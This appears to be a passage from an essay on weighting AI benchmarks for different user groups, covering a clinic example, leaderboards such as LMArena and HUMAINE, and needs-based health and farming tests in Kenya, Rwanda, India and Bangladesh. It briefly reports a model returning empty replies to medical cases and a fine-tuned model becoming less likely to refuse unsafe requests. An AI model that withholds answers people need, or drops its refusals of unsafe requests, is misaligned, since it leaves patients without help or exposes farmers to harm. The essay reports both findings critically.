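*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) describes a similar experiment that evened out the difficulty of the questions. The rankings then agreed better with those from related benchmarks. Better agreement is a reasonable sign that a ranking reflects more than the quirks of a single test, but related benchmarks can have the same gaps. If none of them included health questions in the clinic's language, they could all rank A as the better model.

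With equal weights for the three categories in the example, A scores 0.717 and B scores 0.750. The order is now right for the clinic. Both scores are still too high, A's by 13 points, because the clinic's tasks are not spread evenly across the categories.

### Letting users choose the weights

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, built a leaderboard on which users pick topics, set a weight for each and see the ranking change. Their data are 135,634 votes on 53 models, cast between April and July 2025 on LMArena, a website where people put a question to two models and vote for the better answer. About 30% of the questions concerned programming and AI development.

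The correlation between the topic ranking and the overall ranking was above 0.93 for home maintenance and applied engineering, so anyone interested in those topics could use the overall ranking. It was lower for building web pages (0.70) and processing data (0.60). None of the eight Claude models made the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1 was 19th overall and first in mathematics.

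Ten people who work with AI tried the leaderboard in interviews. Such interviews can show how people use the tool, but not whether they end up with better models. Users also have to know how much each topic matters to them. They can read sample questions before including a topic, which should help, since a name like "data processing" could cover very different work.

### Weighting people instead of tasks

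LMArena's voters are volunteers, whose preferences may differ from the general public's. Pollsters adjust for this by giving more weight to people from groups underrepresented in their sample. Suppose people choose between answers from models A and B, and B wins 60% of the votes of people over 55 and 45% of everyone else's. If a fifth of the voters are over 55, B gets 48% overall and loses. If two-fifths of the population are over 55, reweighting the votes to match raises B's share to 51%, and B wins.

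HUMAINE, a leaderboard from the research-recruitment company Prolific, applies this idea to AI models. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, describe how 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 models. Each participant chose a topic, sent the same messages to two unnamed models and then judged which was better. From these judgements Petrova and colleagues estimated a general rating for each model, plus an adjustment for each age group, ethnic group and political affiliation. They then averaged the adjustments in proportion to each group's share of the population:

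adjusted rating = general rating + census-weighted average of the group adjustments

They scaled down the adjustments before adding them, so that three characteristics together would not count for more than one.

Age affected the rankings most. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with an estimated 96% probability of being the best model.

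These figures show how far the groups' rankings differ from the overall ranking. The census adjustment probably changes models' positions less, because it averages all the groups and some of their differences cancel.

As is usual with survey weights, the adjustment can correct the share of older people in the sample but not how they differ from others their age. A 70-year-old who does paid online studies may be more comfortable with computers than most people that age. Petrova and colleagues also didn't adjust for education or income. No set of weights could make the ratings represent people in Kenya, since everyone in the sample lived in the United States or Britain.

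Recruiting different people also changed the tasks. Programming made up about 30% of LMArena's questions, while technical assistance made up only 2.4% of the HUMAINE conversations. Nearly 72% of the HUMAINE conversations were requests for information, and health was the most common subject.

### A benchmark with no health questions

Suppose the benchmark in the example has no health questions at all. The clinic's remaining weights are 5% for coding and 35% for writing, which become 12.5% and 87.5% when scaled to total 100%. A then scores 0.856 and B scores 0.844. Both scores are far too high and the wrong model is ahead, even though every number in the calculation is correct.

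If we scale up the other weights, we assume that each model is as good at giving health advice as it is at everything else. Deaton and Dupriez had to make a similar assumption about rent.

A sounder calculation treats the score on the missing 60% as unknown. Coding and writing contribute 0.343 to A's score, and health could add anything from 0 to 0.6, so A's true score is between 0.343 and 0.943. B's is between 0.338 and 0.938. These ranges are almost identical, so the benchmark doesn't help the clinic choose between the models. For the copywriters, who give health only 5% of the weight, the range would be 0.05 wide. The uncertainty from a gap in coverage is therefore proportional to the weight a group would give the missing tasks.

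A benchmark can also include a category but have almost no relevant data for it. In HUMAINE, 65% of participants' comparisons of models on trust, ethics and safety ended in a tie, compared with 10% when they chose an overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have become similarly safe, or that people's everyday conversations seldom test safety. If the second explanation is right, giving the safety ratings more weight wouldn't help anyone find a safer model.

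### Health questions in the wrong language

The designers might instead include 50 health questions but write them in English. Suppose A scores 0.75 on these but would score 0.40 in the clinic's language. Reweighting then gives A a score of 0.793, when its true score is 0.583.

The error in A's score is the weight on health multiplied by the mistake in the health score, 0.60 × (0.75 − 0.40) = 0.21, or 21 points. With the benchmark's original weight of 5%, the same mistake would have added less than 2 points. Reweighting makes the error twelve times as large. So the people who gain most from new weights are also the most exposed to poor measurement in the category they care about.

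The ranking may also be wrong. If B also scored 0.75 in English, A would lead by 0.793 to 0.788. The clinic's ranking is correct only if B would score above about 0.76 in English.

Solving this requires testing each model in the language concerned. Taking a fixed number of points off every model's English score wouldn't work, because models lose different amounts outside English. In the example, A loses 35 points and B loses 15, and the tests of small models in Hausa showed that real models differ at least as much.

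A category score can fail to hold for a group for reasons other than language. LMArena's mathematics ranking depends on which answers people prefer, and a student may care more about which answers are right. Jung and colleagues used two AI models to check the answers to 2,143 mathematics questions. When one answer was right and the other wrong, voters chose the right one only 74% of the time. When both were right, voters still picked a winner 56% of the time, perhaps for the style of the explanation. MiniMax-M1 ranked first in mathematics by votes but fourth by accuracy. A student who gave mathematics a weight of 100% would still get a ranking based partly on style.

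### 132 questions out of 1,000

With the right health questions in the right language, the clinic's score is correct on average. But 60% of it depends on 50 questions, so luck has a large influence. Statisticians summarise this loss of precision as an effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted questions that would give an equally precise result:

effective sample size = 1 ÷ (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

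Each *w* is one question's share of the total weight, and the shares add up to 1. *On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference* (2021) contains this version of the formula, which goes back to the statistician Leslie Kish in 1965. *Inverse Probability Weighting in a Post-Bayesian World* (2026) has an equivalent formula for weights that don't add up to 1, which divides the square of their sum by the sum of their squares.

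If all 1,000 questions count equally, each has a share of 0.001 and the formula gives 1,000. The clinic's weights work out as follows.

| | Questions | Share of weight per question | Sum of squared shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 600 | 0.00008 | 0.000004 |
| English writing | 350 | 0.001 | 0.00035 |
| Health advice | 50 | 0.012 | 0.0072 |
| Total | 1,000 | – | 0.00755 |

The effective sample size is 1 ÷ 0.00755, or about 132. One health question now counts as much as 144 coding questions.

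At the 95% level, A's score has a margin of error of about 2 points either way with the original weights and about 8 points with the clinic's weights. If the two models' errors are unrelated, B's lead of 11.5 points has a margin of nearly 12, so a tie is just within that margin. The real margin is probably smaller, because both models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong.

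Kish's formula is an approximation. *balance* (2023), a guide to a software package for survey weights, notes that the formula assumes the weights are unrelated to the results. The clinic's weights are clearly related to the results, because health has both the most weight and the lowest scores. Calculating the margin directly from the category scores gives almost the same answer here, but it won't always.

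Adding more coding and writing questions would hardly help, because even an unlimited number of them could not raise the effective sample size above 50 ÷ 0.60², or 139. Adding another 350 health questions would raise it to about 797 and cut the margin of error to 3 points.

Most reweighting reduces the effective sample by less than this. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) reweighted questions for 120 comparisons between models, and the median comparison kept 90% of its effective sample. Only five kept less than half, and the lowest kept 14%, close to the clinic's 13%.

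The same formula can show how many different things a set of tests measures. Sha and Zhao applied it to the variation in models' scores and found that the leaderboard's six benchmarks amounted to about 1.7 independent ones.

A benchmark also needs more questions if users choose the weights. Each set of weights can have a different winner, so developers who see detailed results have more chances to find a model that wins by luck. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove that in the worst case, the number of questions needed for reliable results grows exponentially with the number of categories, up to a limit set by how many models developers submit. They also attacked four benchmarks. When the attacker could see results by task, 95% of attacks produced a model that came first on the published questions but not on fresh ones, compared with 49% when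 the attacker could see only overall scores that set a new record. How often this happens in ordinary development is unknown.

### Two metres and eight metres

All of this assumes the clinic knows its weights. If it doesn't, it might take a plain average of the categories. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) argues that such an average is usually too optimistic, because users meet a model's weak spots more often than a list of categories suggests.

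Gans compares an AI model to a bridge with one span of 2 metres and one of 8 metres. Longer spans sag more and are more dangerous. An engineer who averages the two gets 5 metres. Someone who walks across spends 20% of the distance on the short span and 80% on the long one, so the average span under their feet is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. In general,

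experienced average = plain average × (1 + CV²)

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The spans have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3, so the result is 5 × (1 + 0.36) = 6.8.

In the full model, possible tasks lie along a line. The AI has the right answers at scattered points and has to estimate between them, with larger expected error in longer gaps. A benchmark with one question per gap counts short and long gaps equally, but a user's tasks can fall anywhere on the line, so more of them land in long gaps. If the points are scattered at random, CV is 1 and the average error on users' tasks is twice that on the benchmark. Doubling the number of points halves both averages but leaves their ratio unchanged.

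The argument depends on people's tasks being spread evenly along the line. But common requests probably also have plenty of training data, which would make the plain average too low for most people. In the example, A's plain average of 0.717 is too low for someone with the benchmark's weights (0.858) and too high for the clinic (0.583). Gans accepts that the correction requires large areas of use to also have high error rates. This is true of the clinic, whose biggest need is A's weakest category, but not of a programmer.

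Gans recommends "deployment weights", which weight each kind of task by its share of real use, estimated from usage records. The score is then a weighted average, and a publisher could report separate versions for, say, consumer chat, office work and coding. Gans would also give more weight to tasks where mistakes are far more serious than in others.

### The questions people stop asking

Usage records are a good source of weights for people whom AI already serves well, but not for the clinic, because people tend to give up on tasks that a model keeps getting wrong.

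Gans's own model shows how this can last. Users learn from experience which tasks an AI does reliably and use it only for those. If a new version improves at something they have stopped trying, they don't find out, so they go on avoiding it. Gans calls this the abstention trap and proves that such an improvement has no effect on users until one of them tries a task outside the range they usually give the AI. The proof assumes that experience with one task reveals nothing about very different ones. In practice, people also hear about improvements from colleagues or the news, which makes the trap easier to escape.

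The next table shows what happens if the clinic's staff ask fewer health questions because the answers are poor, while their needs stay the same.

| Health questions the staff still ask | Health's share of recorded use | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60% | 0.583 | 0.698 |
| One in ten | 13% | 0.797 | 0.812 |
| None | 0% | 0.856 | 0.844 |

When they ask only one question in ten, B's lead has shrunk from 11.5 points to 1.5. Below about one in 24, A moves ahead. If they stop asking questions altogether, the scores match those of a benchmark with no health questions.

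The distortion is worse if each model's score comes from its own usage records. Suppose A's users have stopped asking nine-tenths of their health questions, while B's users, who get better answers, still ask all of them. A then scores 0.797 and B 0.698. The worse model scores higher because its users now ask fewer of the questions it gets wrong.

A developer who relies on these records also has little reason to fix the problem. Raising A's health score from 0.40 to 0.60 would add 12 points to its score for the clinic. With weights from users who bring A only one in ten of their health questions, the same improvement adds 2.6 points, and with weights from users who have stopped asking A about health, it adds nothing.

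Spending data have the same flaw. A family that cannot afford medicine spends nothing on it, so a basket based on that family's spending contains no medicine.

Low use can also mean that people need little help. The staff might ask a chatbot few health questions because an experienced doctor works next door, in which case a low weight is correct. But the usage records would look the same if the staff needed help and didn't ask the chatbot for it. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to ask people what they needed help with, including the problems they never took to a chatbot. Rutunda and colleagues did part of this by collecting questions from Rwandan health workers.

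## Could AI be tested against a standard set of needs?

Once researchers know what people need help with, they can follow Allen and hold constant what a person must be able to get from an AI system, rather than only changing the weights in an average. The system, the language and even the form of the test can vary from place to place.

Take a parent who has to decide whether a feverish child must see a doctor. A test could work like this:

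1. Name the need. A parent can find out whether the fever requires a doctor, and how soon.
2. Set a minimum. For example, at least 95% of answers must be correct under national guidelines and clear enough for a parent to repeat back.
3. Let the rest vary. Testers might use spoken Hausa over a phone line in one place and English text on a smartphone in another. Local clinicians write the cases, because malaria is a likely cause of fever in some countries and rare in others.
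4. Report whether each group can reach the minimum with any system available to it, and what the cheapest such system costs.

The last step is to find the cheapest system that passes, much as Allen looks for the cheapest diet that meets his requirements. An English speaker might get a good enough answer from a free app, while a Hausa speaker might need a larger model, speech recognition and a paid call. If no system passes in Hausa, there is no cost to report, just as no diet meets Allen's requirements in a country where nobody sells a source of vitamin C.

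### Good at coding, bad at fevers

Suppose researchers test two models for one group of users on four needs.

| Need | Minimum | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a short program | 80% | 99%, pass | 82%, pass |
| Writing a formal letter | 80% | 98%, pass | 84%, pass |
| Knowing when a feverish child must see a doctor | 95% | 80%, fail | 96%, pass |
| Getting a pesticide dose right | 95% | 91%, fail | 96%, pass |
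| Average | – | 92% | 89.5% |

A has the higher average because its large leads on programs and letters make up for its worse advice on fevers and pesticides. Under the minimums, a lead on programs doesn't count once both models are above 80%. Giving health more weight would also put B ahead, but a parent still couldn't tell from the new average that A's fever advice is below the minimum.

Pass marks lose information. If the pass mark is 95%, scores of 20% and 94% are both fails. Pass marks also exaggerate small differences. In a test with 100 fever cases, a model whose true rate is 96% fails by chance about one time in five, and a model whose true rate is 93% passes more than one time in four. Testers should therefore publish the rates alongside the verdicts and use a larger number of cases when a verdict matters.

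Ranking models by how many thresholds they meet brings back some of the trade-offs. Under such a ranking, a model that fails only on fevers ties with one that fails only on letters. *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (2026), a formal study of the idea that what matters is having enough, distinguishes this kind of ranking from one with only two classes, enough and not enough.

### Questions from the people who would ask them

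Several recent evaluations use parts of this design. In India, the data company Karya, the Collective Intelligence Project and Microsoft Research built a health test called Samiksha from questions written by ordinary chatbot users. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers first interviewed five civil-society organisations that work on health, then sorted the answers into topics such as maternal health and care of the elderly. Fifteen paid workers then wrote questions they might ask a doctor, nurse or pharmacist, in Hindi, Kannada or Malayalam.

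One worker asked what to do when older women at home say to breastfeed a baby immediately after birth but hospital doctors prevent it. A translated medical exam is unlikely to contain that question. The workers wrote 810 questions at 10 rupees each, for a total of 8,100 rupees before the costs of training, coordination and review.

These writers don't represent everyone the test is meant to serve. They were 19 to 36 years old, all but one had been to university, and all used chatbots regularly. Hamna and colleagues also found that questions written from scratch tended to be less urgent than the ones people ask in practice, so a test like this could easily include too few urgent questions, such as what to do for a child with a fever.

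The full version has 23,785 questions in 11 languages on health, law, education and finance, with advice from 14 organisations. Bhat, Hamna and colleagues report in *Samiksha* that the models' rankings depended on how native speakers judged the answers. GPT-5 came last of 14 models, with an average of 2.43, when people rated answers one at a time from 1 to 3, but second when they compared answers in pairs.

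Raters called both answers bad in 23.8% of comparisons, and in 39.3% of those in Tamil. For someone who needs a usable answer, this matters more than the ranking, because it makes little difference which of two bad answers wins. The ratings of single answers look much better, with an average of 2.57, partly because each is itself an average of scores for content, language, trustworthiness and local knowledge. An answer still gets 2.5 if it has full marks on the other three but the rater would not trust it without an expert's check.

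### Nurses' cases in Kenya

Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, come closer to a minimum standard. Nurses in three Kenyan counties wrote cases from their work, and family doctors scored answers to 507 of them from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. The researchers estimated both the average scores and the chance that an answer would score at least 4. For all five models, that chance was above 90% on most criteria. For local clinicians, it was only 11% on the criterion of not leaving out critical information.

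The comparison was uneven. The clinicians, most of whom had less than a year's experience, wrote as they might to a nurse, with a median of 100 words. The models were instructed to answer as a professor of primary healthcare, and their median lengths ranged from 377 to 1,015 words.

Passing all the criteria at once is also harder than passing each one separately, and a nurse needs an answer that is accurate, complete and safe. If an answer had a 90% chance of passing each of 11 criteria and the failures were unrelated, 31% of answers would pass all 11 (0.9¹¹ = 0.31). Failures probably cluster in the same answers, so the real share would be higher.

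The markers often disagreed. Their agreement ranged from −0.10 to 0.55, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) proposes at least 0.80, on a similar scale, for scores that decide whether a system may be used. The low agreement may be partly due to the high marks, since this kind of statistic can be low when nearly every answer gets a 4 or 5. Even so, these marks would be a poor basis for a binding pass or fail.

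The models' answers cost about one to two cents per case, compared with $3.35 for a clinician's, but testing the models is expensive. For the Rwandan study, Rutunda and colleagues paid nurses about $0.48 to check and sort each question and linguists $1.13 to correct each transcript and translation, which came to roughly $10,000 for the whole set. They paid expert markers $9.17 per assessment. If each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers asked one question every working day, checking all the answers at a tenth of the markers' rate would cost over $13 million a year.

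Neither study yet shows whether every group of patients gets good enough advice. The Kenyan test was in English and had at most 46 cases in each area of care, too few to judge a model on newborns or mental health. The Rwandan set contains 1,133 questions on malaria but only 72 on gender-based violence. Both used cases that health workers had written up for the purpose. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to record real consultations in two Rwandan districts instead.

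### A bean farmer's phone call

Farming services show why the form of the test has to vary. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar that people reach by phone, WhatsApp or app. A farmer in Embu County calls and asks in Swahili when to plant her beans. Software transcribes the question, translates it into English and fetches a weather forecast. A language model writes a reply, and another program translates it into Swahili and reads it out five to eight seconds after she asked.

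A mistake at any step can spoil the answer, so testing the language model alone isn't enough. For Gikuyu, another Kenyan language, developers recorded 275 hours of speech from more than 500 farmers and built the best speech recogniser then available. When they connected it to translation software, much of the meaning was lost, possibly because programs differed in how they wrote Gikuyu's accents.

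In a survey of over 800 users, satisfaction was higher than for similar digital services. But 33% did not find the information easy to understand, and people with less education had this problem more often. If a test required users to understand the answer, the service would have failed it for a third of them, despite the high average satisfaction. The true share may be larger, because 30% of respondents had a degree or similar qualification, far more than among small farmers in general.

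*Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts* (2026) reports something close to pass rates by group. GPT-4o judged whether transcripts of farmers' questions were good enough to answer from. With the best system for each language, it rated 73% of transcripts at least acceptable in Telugu, 63% in Hindi and 50% in Odia. Yet the share of words the software got wrong, which is the usual measure, was twice as high in Telugu as in Hindi. The Telugu errors may have fallen on less important words, but GPT-4o may also have been more lenient in Telugu.

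*KrishokChat* (Reza, Nimi and Shahid, 2026), from Bangladesh, is the closest match to Allen's idea of fixing the requirement and letting the form vary. The researchers took correct answers from 284 official farming publications and varied the questions across six forms of Bengali, but kept chemical names and doses the same. They also collected 1,000 questions from farmers, 300 of them in interviews about what each farmer would bring to a government adviser.

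Even when the researchers supplied the relevant passage, between 4% and 7% of the models' answers contained chemical information that the passage didn't support. At that rate, if 1,000 farmers each asked one question, at least 40 would get such an answer. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the farmers would do without the models.

### The lowest score

Reporting results for the worst-served group is a simpler step, and some benchmarks make it possible. *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (2026), a coding test in ten languages, gives results by language for the three leading models. GPT-5.5 came first in Arabic, Spanish, Japanese and Serbian, but Gemini 3.5 Flash had the most even scores across languages, with none below 52%. The tasks differ between languages, so part of any difference in scores between languages reflects how hard the tasks were.

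*Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) instead reports the gap between a model's best and worst language. Among widely used languages, the small model Qwen3-8B had a gap of 3 points on a reading test and 31 points on an instruction-following test. The gap alone can mislead readers. A model that scores 60% in English and 58% in Hausa has a much smaller gap than one that scores 95% and 80%, but Hausa speakers would be better off with the second.

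The lowest score has a weakness too, because chance tends to make it too low. If a model's true rate is 80% in all ten languages and each is tested with 50 questions, the lowest result will typically be around 71%.

### How far the comparison with food goes

Critics could dispute Allen's vitamin allowances, but a severe lack of niacin causes a recognisable disease. No comparable sign shows when someone gets too little help from AI. Experts also disagree about what counts as a basic need. In interviews for *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026), a study of disability assessment, most psychologists included emotional and social needs, while most physicians took the term to mean bodily functioning and self-care.

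The thresholds are often rules of thumb. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) gives the example of the 80% rule, under which a disadvantaged group should be selected at least 80% as often as the most favoured group. Such a rule limits inequality but doesn't guarantee that anyone gets enough. A model that gives good advice to 50% of English speakers and 40% of Hausa speakers would satisfy it.

Needs for AI also change faster than needs for food. A village may stop needing a chatbot's fever advice when a clinic opens, and start needing help with forms when the government moves them online. The right answer can also differ between neighbours. When Collis and colleagues tried to write farming questions with one correct answer, the answer often depended on the previous crop, the fertiliser already used and what the farmer could afford. Half of the surveyed farmers who had not followed the advice said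 they lacked the money or could not get the supplies.

Allen can add up the cost of food, fuel and rent because a household pays for them all from one budget. The cost of AI answers can be added up too, but the total is a poor measure of benefit. An answer costs only a cent or two, so the main obstacles are more likely to be the lack of a phone, a connection or the recommended medicine. A count of people who can meet each need would therefore be more useful than the cost of an AI basket.

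### Harms that good answers cannot offset

If a severe harm has a finite weight, enough small benefits can outweigh it. If one dangerous reply to a suicidal person counts as much as 10,000 bad emails, a model can make up for that reply by writing 10,001 emails well. Some people would reject that exchange no matter how many good emails the model wrote. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) draws on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of central human capabilities, and interprets it to mean that no capability can be removed without violating human dignity.

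A separate limit on severe harm avoids the exchange. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a medical benchmark built from 100 real cases that doctors had sent to specialists, plus 1,000 variants, and counts the cases in which following a model's advice could cause severe harm. The share ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test.

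The limit can't reasonably be zero, since every model would fail. A doctor who did nothing would also fail, because doing nothing carried a risk of severe harm in 37% of the cases. A fairer minimum would require a system to do clearly better than the help a group can already get.

If the only rule were against harmful statements, an AI could also satisfy it by saying nothing useful. *IatroBench* (2026) scores harm from bad medical advice separately from harm from omissions. GPT-5.2 did better than Claude Opus on bad advice (0.09 against 0.16, where lower is better) but worse on omissions (1.13 against 0.79). GPT-5.2's omission score includes 18 empty replies, each scored 4. Without them, its average would be about 0.65, lower than that of Opus, which also did the grading. The study's original plan excluded empty replies, but an empty reply fails a patient who needs an answer.

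### Studying for the test

A developer can train a model on a published test, whereas measuring the vitamin C in a cabbage doesn't change the cabbage. When Wu and colleagues trained two models on public test cases, both became nearly perfect on those cases but not on the private ones. Collis and colleagues kept their set of 114 farming questions private so that developers couldn't train models on it.

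Training for one requirement can also make a model worse at another. When Reza and colleagues trained a model on KrishokChat, its general farming answers improved, but it became less likely to refuse unsafe requests. A set of minimums would at least reveal this trade-off, if the testers published the requirements and a few examples and kept replacing the hidden cases.

The communities concerned can't check whether hidden test questions reflect their needs. Letting a rotating panel of local people review the questions would help, though each extra reader makes a leak more likely.

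### Who decides what is enough?

Experts are the best judges of whether an answer is correct. The workers in the Samiksha pilot found accuracy hard to assess and were more confident about clarity and relevance. But lists written by experts can leave out what people learn from experience. *BhashaBench V1* (2025), an Indian benchmark built on professional exams, acknowledges that it may favour formal education over this kind of knowledge.

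The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* argues that communities should shape the tests, rather than leaving them to distant Western institutions, because users know which questions come up and whether they can act on the answers. But communities don't all want the same kind of answer. One organisation in the Samiksha pilot favoured reassuring, slightly optimistic answers, while another wanted complete facts with references. Health workers tended to prefer short replies, and patients longer ones.

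Public bodies have the authority to settle such disputes, and in some fields they already have. *Pezego-HITL* (2026), a farming system for Ghana, checks draft advice against registered pesticide ingredients before an agronomist sees it. No new panel has to decide whether a banned pesticide is acceptable. But a government might prefer a test that leaves out questions about how to appeal against its own decisions.

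A public test can also hide failures in an average. *Inspect India Evals* (2026), from India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, combines six benchmarks into one index. The two best of the five models scored 80% on the index. Scores on one component, safety in digital public services, ranged from 20% to 100%.

Companies are the least suitable judges of their own products. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that they have more reason to influence a benchmark as more depends on its results, and calls for independent testing with public support. Users could sensibly name the needs, while experts mark the answers and a public body sets the minimums. That body should set them before anyone runs the test, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) recommends for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities.

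### The case for one fixed score

A single score with fixed tasks and weights allows comparison over time, which was also one of the Atkinson commission's reasons for keeping the World Bank's poverty line. If Kenya raised its standard for fever advice, fewer models might pass even if all of them had improved.

Comparing models also requires a common test. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), Indian developers report results on benchmarks that overlap little. Sarvam AI, for example, gives results on IndiVibe, while Krutrim-2's developer uses BharatBench. Separate local requirements could reduce the overlap further.

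Fixed weights are also harder to choose in a model's favour, but minimums are at least as easy to choose that way as weights are. In the invented example, A fails on fevers and pesticides. If its developer persuaded the testers to lower those two minimums to 80% and 90%, A would pass everything and still have the higher average.

Such a test would also be expensive. Four needs, 11 languages and three ways of reaching the system make 132 combinations. With 100 cases for each, people would have to mark 13,200 answers per model, which would cost about $121,000 at the Rwandan rate even with one marker per answer. AI graders are much cheaper, but in the Samiksha pilot their scores had a correlation of only about 0.13 with people's. Bhat and colleagues later made such graders more reliable by adjusting them to human ratings, though limits remained in Indian languages.

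The cost of human marking is a good reason to keep the list of needs short. A fixed score could still track general progress, while testers spend the marking budget on a few needs where a bad answer is dangerous and on the groups most likely to receive bad answers.
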